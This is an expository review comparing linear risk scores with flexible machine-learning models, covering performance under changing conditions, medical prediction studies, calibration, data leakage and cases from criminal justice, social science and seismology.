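Even with the factor missing, the interaction stays useful if the colleges never change their grading. If they do change it, the best overall weight for grades will probably change, which would also hurt the linear score. Lin and colleagues' result gives no reason to think that curves and interactions are usually less stable than straight-line trends. Only data from changing environments can settle that question.

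### Hand's bank loans

Hand compared a decision tree with linear discriminant analysis on a bank's records of 92,258 customers who took out unsecured loans between January 1993 and November 1997. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded among later customers. The data had 17 predictors, and about 9% of the customers turned out to be bad risks. Because bad risks were rare, Hand gave errors on them more weight, so that the two classes counted equally overall.

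The linear rule caught up with the tree, but Hand doesn't report that it did better. The evidence is one pair of smoothed curves for one data set, with no margin of error. If the measure were squared error, equal errors would mean that about half of the extra pattern the tree had learned carried over to the new data, or somewhat more if the tree also had more estimation error than the linear rule.

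We also can't tell from the loan data which kind of change was responsible. Hand names marketing and advertising among the main reasons applicants change, and these affect who applies. If fewer applicants fall near a threshold the tree has learned, the tree's lead will shrink even though the threshold still works. The remedy would then differ, because a lender that later attracted the old kind of applicant would want the tree again.

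Other changes come from the lender. Banks observe repayment only for the applicants they accept, so their training data differ from the population they want to score. They may also redefine default, for instance from three months in arrears to four. Hand thinks fine-tuning a model to the old definition is mostly wasted effort, but he accepts that a simple model won't necessarily do better under the new one.

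### Stronger regularisation as an alternative

In his *Comment*, Jerome Friedman agreed that drift is a serious and neglected problem but disagreed about the remedy. He argued that the general remedy is to fit the training data less closely, and that most modern methods have a setting for this. Older methods restrict the fit by a fixed amount, which may be too much or too little. Friedman saw no reason to expect older methods to be less affected by drift unless one knows what kind of drift is coming.

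He also warned that cross-validation, the usual way of choosing how strongly to regularise, doesn't allow for drift. It repeatedly holds out part of the training data and picks the setting that predicts that part best. The held-out cases come from the old environment, where every real pattern carries over in full, so cross-validation selects too little regularisation for changed conditions. Analysts who suspect drift should therefore regularise more than cross-validation selects.

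Hand accepted this in his *Rejoinder*, but argued that if nobody knows how much extra regularisation the drift requires, there is no reason to think that a heavily regularised modern method will beat an old one. He added that if he had shown a linear rule beating a complex model under drift, critics could have answered with a still more complex model designed for that drift. He was concerned with analysts who apply standard tools without knowing that drift is coming.

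If a model keeps a fraction c of the old nonlinear pattern, its squared error exceeds the linear score's by v(c² − 2cA). The best fraction to keep is A, which the analyst doesn't know. But keeping half of the pattern gives a lower error than dropping it if A is above 0.25, and a lower error than keeping all of it if A is below 0.75.

With v = 0.10 and A = 0.3, the half-strength model is 0.005 better than the linear score and 0.045 better than the full flexible model. At A = 0.8, it is 0.055 better than the linear score and only 0.005 worse than the full model. Moderate extra regularisation is therefore a good hedge even when the drift is known only roughly, which supports Friedman. Hand's objection is strongest when patterns may vanish or reverse, because the linear score then beats every model that keeps any of them.

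### Tests on new schools, regions and hospitals

Gardner and colleagues built TableShift, a set of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which models are trained in one environment and tested in another. They compared 19 methods, including boosted trees (many small decision trees added together), neural networks and several methods designed to stay accurate when conditions change. The table shows how much accuracy a carefully tuned boosted-tree model lost on some of the tasks.

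| Prediction | What differs in the new environment | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.6 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Citizen votes in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

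These losses don't show how harmful a typical change in conditions is, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned models' accuracy clearly changed.

Accuracy in the new environment rose with accuracy in the old one, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods. Accuracy in the old environment and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new one. This is evidence against a strong version of Hand's argument. If the more accurate methods had gained their lead mainly from unstable patterns, that lead should have disappeared in the new environment. However, the figures pool easy and hard tasks, which can hide differences of about a point between methods, and none of the 19 methods was a linear score.

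*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on three of the TableShift tasks with nine newer models. These tabular foundation models learn from a large collection of tables beforehand, then predict from a new table without further fitting. The gap in AUC between the old and new environments ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better in the old environment again tended to do better in the new one. The results agreed less closely on home equity loans, where the models' AUCs lay between 0.70 and 0.74 in the old environment and spread further apart in the new one. This study had no linear baseline either.

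*Beyond IID* (2026), a larger benchmark, compares 11 models, including linear and logistic regression, on 142 data sets. Depending on the application, it tests them on random cases, later cases, or whole groups, such as a hospital or a country, held out from training. Foundation models did best on small data sets and random splits. Tuned tree-based models and neural networks did best on grouped data, so linear models did not generally lead when tested on unfamiliar groups.

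The models' rankings also changed when the researchers replaced the grouped split with a random one on two data sets. The rank correlations between the old and new rankings were only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means identical order. A ranking from a random split can therefore be a poor guide to which model will do best at a new hospital.

### Predicting outside the training range

Covariate shift can make a linear score less accurate even when the relationship between the predictors and the outcome stays the same. The best straight line through a curve depends on where the cases lie. If the outcome is the square of X, the best line has a slope of 1 when X is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a slope of 3 when it is spread evenly from 1 to 2.

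A line fitted on the lower range does well there, but on the upper range its average squared error is 1.34, while predicting the new average for everyone would give 0.76. A decision tree does even worse, with an error of 2.53, because it predicts roughly the highest outcome in the training data, about 1, for every new case. A model with X² as a predictor would make no error. Accuracy outside the training range therefore depends on how well the model's form extrapolates, and both lines and trees can extrapolate badly.

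In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (2022), Muckley, Saal and colleagues compared linear regressions on one predictor with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. They used nine scientific data sets, with outcomes such as the strength of concrete and the melting points of compounds. When the data were split at random into training and test sets, the linear regressions had twice the average error of the flexible models. When the researchers held out whole clusters of similar cases to test the models on unfamiliar data, the linear regressions' average error was only 5% higher, and they were more accurate in about 40% of the tasks.

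The single predictor was itself complex, however. For each split, a computer generated half a million candidates by raising recorded measurements to various powers, or taking their logarithms, and multiplying two to five of the results. It kept the candidate that correlated best with the outcome in a separate validation set. In the cluster tests, that set consisted of other clusters, so the search favoured predictors that still worked outside the training clusters. The flexible models, by contrast, ran on default settings. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen nonlinear predictor can carry over to new regions, but weaker evidence that a straight line through raw measurements can.

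In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) studied a model of intermediate complexity that adds up a smooth curve for each predictor and a smooth surface for each pair of predictors. They compared it with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, by cutting regions out of the middle of 40 data sets and testing both models inside the gaps. They used a search algorithm to look for the regions that were hardest to predict from the remaining data.

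The final comparison used only 22 of the 40 data sets. Dimitriadis and colleagues dropped the cases where both models failed in the gaps, both succeeded almost perfectly, or neither had learned the original data well. The smooth model's accuracy fell by less than the trees' on 18 of the 22, and it was more accurate inside the gaps on 16. On average, its drop was smaller by 0.25 of the outcome's variance, but two data sets accounted for over 60% of the total difference. The median difference was 0.12. The table gives the share of variance explained on selected data sets, where a negative figure means the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

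| Data set | Smooth model, ordinary test | Trees, ordinary test | Smooth model, gaps | Trees, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 | −0.275 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.750 | 0.478 |
| Houses | 0.810 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Bias-correction | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.111 | 0.748 |
| Cpu-act (dropped) | 0.985 | 0.984 | −111 | −5.7 |
| Cpu-small (dropped) | 0.977 | 0.979 | −232 | −5.5 |

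The last two rows matter when choosing a model for safety, because the smooth model's errors there were about 20 and 40 times as large as the tree model's. Both models failed on these data sets, so the rules excluded them. A smooth model can predict extreme values where it has no data to constrain it, while a tree's predictions stay close to the outcomes in its training data.

This study supports restricting a model to smooth curves and pairwise interactions when it has to fill gaps in the data. The winning model was nonlinear and the comparison included no linear score, so the study doesn't support removing the curves as well. Dimitriadis and colleagues deliberately tested only covariate shift, so their results don't show what happens when patterns weaken or reverse.

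### Linear cues that reverse

A linear score can learn an unstable pattern as easily as a flexible model can, if the pattern is linear. It could, for example, give weight to the scanner mark that predicts illness at only one hospital. Reddy and colleagues simulated a subtler case, in which an unrecorded factor differs between environments and a linear regression learns a relationship with the wrong sign.

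In an invented example, three hospitals have patients with average ages of 60, 70 and 80, and average stays of 9, 7 and 5 days. The hospitals with older patients have more staff, which shortens stays, but nobody recorded staffing. Within each hospital, every extra ten years of age lengthens the stay by one day. If ages have a standard deviation of five years within each hospital, a regression on the pooled records predicts that stays get about 1.2 days shorter with every extra ten years of age. At a fourth hospital, where older patients also stay longer, the regression ranks patients by expected stay in reverse order.

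A flexible model given only age would make much the same mistake, so the useful remedy is to add another predictor. Reddy and colleagues found that a linear regression recovered the right direction when they added summaries of each environment, such as the predictor's average there. In the hospital example, a linear score using both the patient's age and the hospital's average age would fit all three hospitals correctly. It would work at the fourth if staffing and average age were related in the same way there. Adding a recorded stand-in for the hidden factor, such as nurses per patient, would be safer.

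Dropping predictors just to make a model look more stable can make its predictions worse. Reddy and colleagues cite a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 prediction tasks, in which models using all available predictors did better than models restricted to plausible causes of the outcome, in both the old and the new environments.

### Stable accuracy and good accuracy

A model that learned nothing in training has no learned accuracy to lose when conditions change. *TimeSynth* (Haque, Goudar and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in forecasting. Earlier forecasting studies had reported that simple linear models could match complex neural networks.

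In one study, researchers generated artificial waves, with settings derived from recordings of pulses and heartbeats, and used 12 models, three of them linear, to forecast how each wave would continue. They trained the models on waves in one range of frequencies, then tested them on slower and faster ones. The linear models had collapsed to forecasting a simple oscillation, or sometimes just the average, whatever the input, so although their errors in frequency and timing hardly changed, this was not a sign of robustness. They were already inaccurate before the change, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.09 in the height of the wave, against 0.011 for the best nonlinear model.

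Clean artificial waves contain much more learnable structure than most records of people, so linear risk scores may not collapse in the same way. But this result shows why how much accuracy falls is a poor basis for choosing a model. In TableShift, some methods designed to resist change lost less accuracy partly because they were less accurate in the old environment, and no method consistently beat the ordinary ones.

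The same thing happens in the example with A = 0.8. When the environment changes, the flexible model's error rises from 0 to 0.004 and the linear score's error falls from 0.100 to 0.064, but the flexible model's error is still lower by 0.06.

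## Medical risk prediction

Medicine has the largest number of direct comparisons between linear scores and flexible models. Some researchers also tested both kinds of model on later patients or at another hospital, a comparison missing from benchmarks that had no linear score, such as TableShift.

### The 2019 review

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and only eight events (patients with the rarer outcome) per predictor. Fifty-eight of the studies reported usable AUCs, which gave 282 comparisons.

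An AUC can't exceed 1, so a gain of 0.02 is harder to achieve at 0.95 than at 0.65. The review therefore compared the models on a scale without that ceiling:

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

It gave larger test sets more weight and allowed for many studies supplying several comparisons. It also rated each comparison for bias. A comparison had a low risk of bias only if the testing was clearly sound and both models used the same predictors, treated continuous measurements the same way, and used the same methods to select variables and handle rare outcomes. The last column of the table shows the results converted back to AUCs.

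| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | Machine learning's AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning's entire advantage over logistic regression came from the comparisons at high risk of bias. The most common problem was with the testing methods, which were unclear or possibly biased in 68% of the studies. Some researchers, for example, may have tuned a model's settings on the same patients they used to test it. This raises the test score of a model with many settings more than that of logistic regression.

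The average difference in the fair comparisons was zero, but the true difference could be about 0.03 in AUC in either direction. The average also includes some weak machine learning models. Thirty of the studies used single decision trees, which did worse than the other machine learning methods, and almost all the neural networks had only one hidden layer. But few researchers had tried to improve the logistic regression either. Only seven studies looked for nonlinear effects, and 63 didn't mention interactions.

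### Reviews since 2019

*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies on predicting whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. Twenty reported AUCs for both logistic regression and machine learning on the same data. The best machine learning model's AUC was higher than logistic regression's by a median of 0.028, and by 0.01 in the only comparison on later patients.

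Sixteen studies had enough information to pool, and their average lead was larger, at 0.33 on the logit scale or about 0.056 in AUC. Christodoulou and colleagues found almost exactly the same lead in comparisons at high risk of bias, and 13 of these 16 studies were also at high risk. The other three had a similar lead of 0.059, but its 95% interval (−0.030 to 0.125) is too wide to tell whether bias was responsible. Shahzad and colleagues add that comparing the best of several tuned models with one untuned regression favours machine learning by design.

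Other reviews differ on which type of model has the higher AUC. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers stroke patients who fare badly even though doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 and machine learning models 0.81, but the machine learning results ranged much more widely, from 0.65 to 0.98. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery. In tests on outside patients, two machine learning models had a pooled AUC of 0.846 and four regression models 0.775, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). Both reviews compare models from different studies, so differences between the patients may affect the results as much as the method does.

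None of these reviews shows a reliable advantage for machine learning under fair testing, so the 2019 finding has held, although the reviews don't rule out a small advantage.

### Later patients and other health systems

In *Fracture Risk Prediction in Adults Over 50 Years Old*, Qian, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models on 11,510 people in New York who had had a bone density scan, 858 of whom later had a fracture. They tested the models on 1,932 people in Indiana, with 180 fractures. The linear model was Cox regression, which uses a weighted sum to predict how soon an event will happen.

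*Predicting High-Risk Colorectal Polyps in African Americans Using Pre-Colonoscopy Clinical Features* (Qolomany, Deverapall and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 4,681 patients at a hospital in Washington and tested them on 1,562 patients from the next two years. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Pall, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a US health survey of 15,685 people and tested boosted trees on a telephone survey of nearly 1.3 million.

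| Prediction | Model | Training population | Later patients or another population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture (C-index) | Cox regression | 0.779 | 0.714 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| High-risk polyps (AUC) | Logistic regression | 0.570 | 0.633 |
| | Neural network | 0.776 | 0.665 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | Logistic regression | 0.776 | not reported |
| | Boosted trees | 0.794 | 0.717 |

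In the fracture study, Cox regression did best in New York and gradient boosting did best in Indiana. The reversal may be due to chance, since the Indiana figures have 95% intervals about 0.10 wide, but it does not support the idea that linear scores lose less accuracy on new data. The other two flexible models did worse than Cox regression in both places. All the models received a count of how many of 22 diagnoses each patient had, instead of the separate diagnoses. This count weights the diagnoses equally, and the flexible models could not use it to find interactions between particular diseases.

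The polyp study is ambiguous evidence of overfitting. The neural network's AUC fell by 0.11 on later patients while logistic regression's rose by 0.06, but the neural network still scored higher. Its original score is hard to believe, because random forests and boosted trees, which can learn similar patterns, reached only 0.59 and 0.57 on the original patients. Either an error in the original test or a change in the patients could have caused the fall.

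The diabetes study shows how a predictor with the same name can measure different things in different datasets. In the training survey, 25% of people counted as physically active, compared with 76% in the telephone survey. Pall and colleagues think this difference probably reflects how the two surveys measured activity. Any model that gives weight to this predictor, linear or nonlinear, would have this error in its predictions.

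Flexible models can also do worse than linear ones when data are plentiful. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) used the primary care records of 570,125 older people in the UK to train models that predict emergency admission within a year. Their neural network used the order and timing of events in each patient's history. In cross-validation, its AUC was slightly higher than that of a regularised logistic regression (0.712 against 0.705). On a separate test set, its AUC was 0.702, compared with 0.733 for the logistic regression and 0.710 for a random forest.

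A shortage of patients is unlikely to explain this result. Aslam and colleagues suggest that primary care records are too sparse and irregular for a method designed for denser sequences. They had expected the timing of events to add information about risk, and it may do so in hospital data, where staff record events much more often.

*Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, an Australian study, also found the highest AUC with logistic regression (0.62), followed by a random forest (0.60) and boosted trees (0.55). It contrasts these results with an earlier study of older heart failure patients, in which boosted trees reached 0.80 and beat logistic regression. The earlier study's data included detailed laboratory results, medication records and measures of physical activity, which gave the flexible models more information to use.

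### Calibration and pretrained models

Few of these studies report calibration in any detail, even though a doctor deciding on treatment needs a correct probability as well as a correct ranking. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of the studies they reviewed did not address it. Of the 48 live-birth studies, only four reported the calibration slope.

The slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and predictions of 50% are correct. A prediction of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, but the true odds are the square root of that, 3 to 1, which is a risk of 75%. Likewise, patients with a prediction of 10% have a true risk of 25%.

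In the study of emergency admissions, the calibration slope was 0.82 for logistic regression, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.39 for the neural network. Aslam and colleagues had already applied Platt scaling, which refits the intercept and slope on known outcomes. This refit should bring the calibration slope close to 1 if the patients used for it resemble the test patients. A slope of 0.39 may therefore reflect a problem with the refit as well as with the network.

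Researchers can't measure exactly how wrong a predicted risk is in real data, because they see only whether the event happened. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) therefore used simulated patients with known risks. It compared three pretrained models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression designed for rare events. The 48 main scenarios had 200 to 3,000 training patients and an event rate of 3%, 10% or 30%. The true relationship was linear in some scenarios and included curves or interactions in others.

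| Pretrained model | Calibration error similar to logistic regression | Better | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The pretrained models were better than logistic regression only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate (about six events). In that setting, logistic regression's predictions were far too extreme. TabICLv2 was worse with 3,000 patients at the same event rate, where it underestimated risk.

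The results favour pretrained models more than these counts suggest. Ebrahim's margins for calling two models similar were so wide that even perfect predictions counted as only similar to logistic regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. In 1,000 further designs drawn at random, the pretrained models had clearly lower calibration error in 25% to 38% and clearly higher calibration error in none.

A model can be well calibrated without separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so a linear score can miss an interaction and still be well calibrated. Ebrahim cites early clinical studies in which TabPFN ranked patients at least as well as logistic regression and boosted trees. Shahzad and colleagues mention a preprint of their own in which TabPFN had an AUC of 0.650 and logistic regression 0.667, but the test set contained only 38 live births, too few to show which model was better.

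Ebrahim also tested the models on four real clinical data sets. Every model's calibration got worse when the event rate differed between the training population and the new one, and refitting on 500 local patients largely corrected this. In the simulations, however, refitting on only 100 patients made calibration worse for models trained on 500.

### What an overall AUC can hide

AUC compares every patient who had the event with every patient who didn't, including pairs that any doctor would find easy to tell apart. Suppose 5 of 100 young people and 25 of 100 old people develop diabetes, and a model uses only age group to predict who will. If ties count as half, its AUC for all 200 people is 0.70. Among the old people alone it is 0.50, because the model gives all of them the same risk.

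In the telephone survey, the diabetes model had an overall AUC of 0.717, but only 0.607 among people aged 60 and over. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because age separates people less well once they are all over 60. Shahzad and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration within each group, which none of the live-birth studies had reported. Two models with the same AUC can give the same patient quite different risks.

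AUC also ignores the costs of mistakes. Net benefit includes them by starting from the threshold at which a doctor would act:

net benefit = share of patients correctly flagged − share falsely flagged × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold. A doctor who tests everyone with a risk above 10% accepts nine false alarms for each case found, so each false alarm counts as one ninth of a case. Testing nobody has a net benefit of zero. Pall and colleagues' model had a positive net benefit at thresholds from 10% to 18%, but a negative one at higher thresholds. It overestimated high risks. Among the tenth of people with the highest predictions, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. Correcting the probabilities would remove the negative net benefit without changing the AUC, so comparing models by AUC alone would show neither the problem nor the improvement.

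### When an AUC is too high

AUC has a practical limit well below 1 when the outcome depends partly on things nobody has recorded. If couples' true chances of a live birth were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that predicted every couple's chance exactly would have an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. If half the couples had a 20% chance and half a 60% chance, the limit would be 0.71.

Models that predict live birth have a pooled AUC of 0.756 when tested on later patients or at another centre. Yet some studies of the same outcome report AUCs of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.999. Shahzad and colleagues treat such figures as signs of a flaw, partly because a third to a half of infertility and early pregnancy loss remains unexplained.

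They found several sources of inflated results. One model's developers described it as pre-treatment, but it used the number of embryos transferred, which nobody knows before treatment. Other studies tested on artificially balanced data, or reported accuracy on the training patients as if it were a test result. The clearest warning sign was a study's failure to say when in the treatment a doctor would use the model. Models from such studies had a pooled AUC of 0.910, against 0.715 for models meant for use before treatment.

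Training accuracy is especially misleading for random forests. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, simulated data in which the best possible AUC was 0.75 or 0.90. In most scenarios, the forests' AUC on their training data was between 0.97 and 1, because the forests learned a small peak of risk around each patient who had the event.

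Despite these peaks, the forests' median AUC on new patients was only 0.025 below the best possible. Barreñada and colleagues also compared forests with a regression that allowed smooth curves on three real data sets, using a version of AUC for several outcomes. On test patients, the forest scored higher for ovarian tumours (0.56 against 0.52) but lower for brain injuries (0.54 against 0.60) and types of stroke (0.35 against 0.41). A near-perfect training AUC is therefore not evidence that a forest predicts well or that it is useless.

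### When machine learning is worth using

In *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to first check whether they need a new model. More than 900 models already exist for decisions about breast cancer. If an existing model is promising, researchers should test and update it before developing a new one.

Researchers have formulas for the minimum number of patients needed to develop a new regression model, but most machine learning methods have no established equivalent and typically need more data. Collins and colleagues suggest running simulations, or plotting accuracy against sample size to see whether accuracy has levelled off. If a flexible model's accuracy is still rising at the full sample size, the model may need more patients.

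They also warn against artificially balancing data in which the outcome is rare, since this distorts the predicted probabilities. Qolomany and colleagues balanced their data this way in the polyp study, as did researchers in several of the live-birth studies. Pall and colleagues instead gave the rarer outcome extra weight in training, which tends to raise predicted risks and may have contributed to the overestimates.

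The case for machine learning is strongest when there are many events and detailed, reliable predictors, such as some of the protein measurements discussed earlier. Even then, researchers should compare it with an equally carefully tuned regression that uses the same predictors, on patients from the place where doctors will use the model. Shahzad and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who favour the complex model, because most of the evidence for it comes from studies at high risk of bias. Qian and colleagues are more open to either choice. They think Cox regression may be enough in many settings, but that flexible models may sometimes predict slightly better in a new health system.

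Better information often improves predictions more than a better algorithm. Shahzad and colleagues rate a live-birth study by Guo and colleagues among the more careful ones. In that study, combining several models raised the AUC by at most 0.006 over the best single model. Adding what doctors learned during treatment raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.731, and it was still 0.719 at a second hospital.

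## Crime, life outcomes, wars, earthquakes and cells

Researchers outside medicine have also compared small linear models with much larger ones. In the five comparisons below, the larger model had little or no advantage, but the reasons differ.

### Reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, counting a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of defendants, and a logistic regression on seven facts about each defendant was correct for 66.6%. A regression on only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, which collects 137 items.

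Comparing two predictors with 137 exaggerates the difference between the models. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that COMPAS collects many facts about changeable circumstances, but few of them count towards its risk score. The formula is also proprietary, so outsiders can't be sure how much it differs from a weighted sum. The result is good evidence that age and criminal record provide most of the usable information in these data, but weak evidence about how linear and flexible models compare.

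Much of the criticism concerned another part of the study, in which 400 people recruited online made the same predictions and were right 62% of the time. Holsinger and colleagues objected that these people saw only relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. It then tested predictions of a rarer outcome, arrest for a violent crime, which applied to 11% of defendants. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, while COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time.

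Anyone could reach that 89% by predicting that nobody would be arrested. When an outcome is rare, accuracy can miss real differences between models. In an invented example, one model gives all 1,000 defendants a 10% risk, while a better model separates them into 200 with a 30% risk and 800 with a 5% risk. Neither gives anyone a risk above 50%, so both predict no arrests and are right 90% of the time, although their AUCs are 0.50 and 0.72.

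Lin, Jung and colleagues found this in real data. When they added ten more risk factors to their regression, such as employment and drug use, its accuracy hardly changed but its AUC rose. This weakens Dressel and Farid's result only a little. In their main data, 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so many predictions lie near 50%, where better information does change the yes-or-no answer.

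### Life outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how families' lives would turn out. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 US families, covering the years from a child's birth to age 9. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and predicted them for families whose outcomes the organisers had withheld. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the household had experienced material hardship, an eviction, a layoff or job training.

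The organisers' benchmark was a linear or logistic regression with four predictors. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9.

The best of the 160 entries explained about 20% of the variance in hardship and grades, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. The benchmark was only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. Even the two most different entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's were to the actual outcomes, and combining entries barely helped. The errors depended mostly on the family and very little on the method. For example, every team did badly on children with unusually high or low grades.

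Some of the winners were linear too. Stanescu, Wang and Yamauchi's *Using LASSO to Assist Imputation and Predict Child Well-being* describes the best entry for material hardship, which used LASSO, a regularised linear model. Its lead over the benchmark therefore came from more predictors or better data preparation, not from curves or interactions.

The low percentages may also understate how useful the predictions for rare events are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, and it warns against comparing explained variance between outcomes with different frequencies. Suppose a model correctly identifies one fifth of families as having an 18% risk of eviction and the rest as having a 3% risk. It explains only about 6% of the variance, but a charity could use it to find families at six times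 the risk of the others.

### Civil war and leakage

Political scientists traditionally used logistic regression to explain past civil wars. Several later papers reported that random forests and boosted trees could predict civil wars much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked these claims. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 focused on predicting civil war, used separate test data and shared all their data and code. Four of the 12 reported that complex models beat logistic regression, and those were the only four in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors. After they corrected the errors, the complex models no longer beat logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

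All four papers had leakage, a relationship between predictors and outcome that exists only because of how researchers collected or prepared the data. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a data set with values already filled in, and one used predictors that stood in for the outcome. The following invented example shows how filling in missing values can reveal the outcome.

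1. A researcher has a table with one row for each country and year. It records whether a civil war began and the country's average income, which is missing in some rows.
2. Software estimates each missing income from the other columns, including the one for war. Known incomes average $1,000 in rows with a war and $5,000 in rows without one, so the software fills in about $1,000 wherever there was a war.
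3. The researcher now splits the rows into training and test data.
4. A decision tree finds that, in the training data, an income of almost exactly $1,000 nearly always goes with a war.
5. The test rows contain the same telltale incomes, so the tree predicts many of their wars correctly.

The tree wouldn't have this clue in real use, because nobody can fill in a missing income using a war that hasn't happened yet. Logistic regression also benefits from the leak, since the filled-in values strengthen the link between low income and war, but it can't treat incomes near $1,000 differently from both $800 and $1,200. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected both kinds of model, but that the complex ones fitted the false patterns more easily. Researchers can prevent this leak by splitting the data first and filling in the test rows without using their outcomes.

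Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types of leakage and count 294 affected papers in 17 fields, which they treat as a minimum.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Reporting accuracy on the training cases |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling in missing values before the split |
| Choosing predictors with the test data | Keeping whatever correlates best with the outcome in the full data |
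| Duplicates | The same record in both the training and test data |
| Predictors that give away the outcome | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Training on the future | Testing on years before the training data |
| Related cases on both sides of the split | Several images of one patient |
| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

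The last type includes testing a model at one hospital and claiming that it works at others. That is a failure to test in a new environment, and many researchers wouldn't call it leakage.

Correcting the errors removed the evidence that complex models are better at predicting civil war, but it didn't prove that simple and complex models predict equally well. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. In one of those nine, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. The regressions might also have predicted better with some effort, because researchers had designed them to explain wars, not predict them.

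### Aftershocks

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, which affects the locations of aftershocks. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published a neural network that predicts where aftershocks occur. Scientific American reports that they used data on more than 131,000 earthquakes and divided the area around each main shock into cells 5 km wide. For each cell, the network turned 12 numbers describing the change in stress into a probability of aftershocks. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the classical physical measure.

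The network had 13,451 parameters in six layers of 50 units and an output. Each unit had 13 parameters in the first layer (12 weights and a constant) and 51 in the other five, and the output had another 51. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reached the same AUC of 0.85 with a logistic regression that had two parameters, a constant and a weight on the logarithm of one overall measure of stress.

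They then replaced stress, which seismologists have to estimate under many assumptions, with two simpler quantities. These were the cell's distance from the rupture and the average slip, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved. Measured in metres, they give the score

s = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 log₁₀(slip)

This model has three parameters and an AUC of 0.86. The weight on distance is −2 times the weight on slip, so the score depends only on slip divided by the square of distance. After a slip of one metre, the model gives a 71% probability of aftershocks at 10 km and 19% at 100 km.

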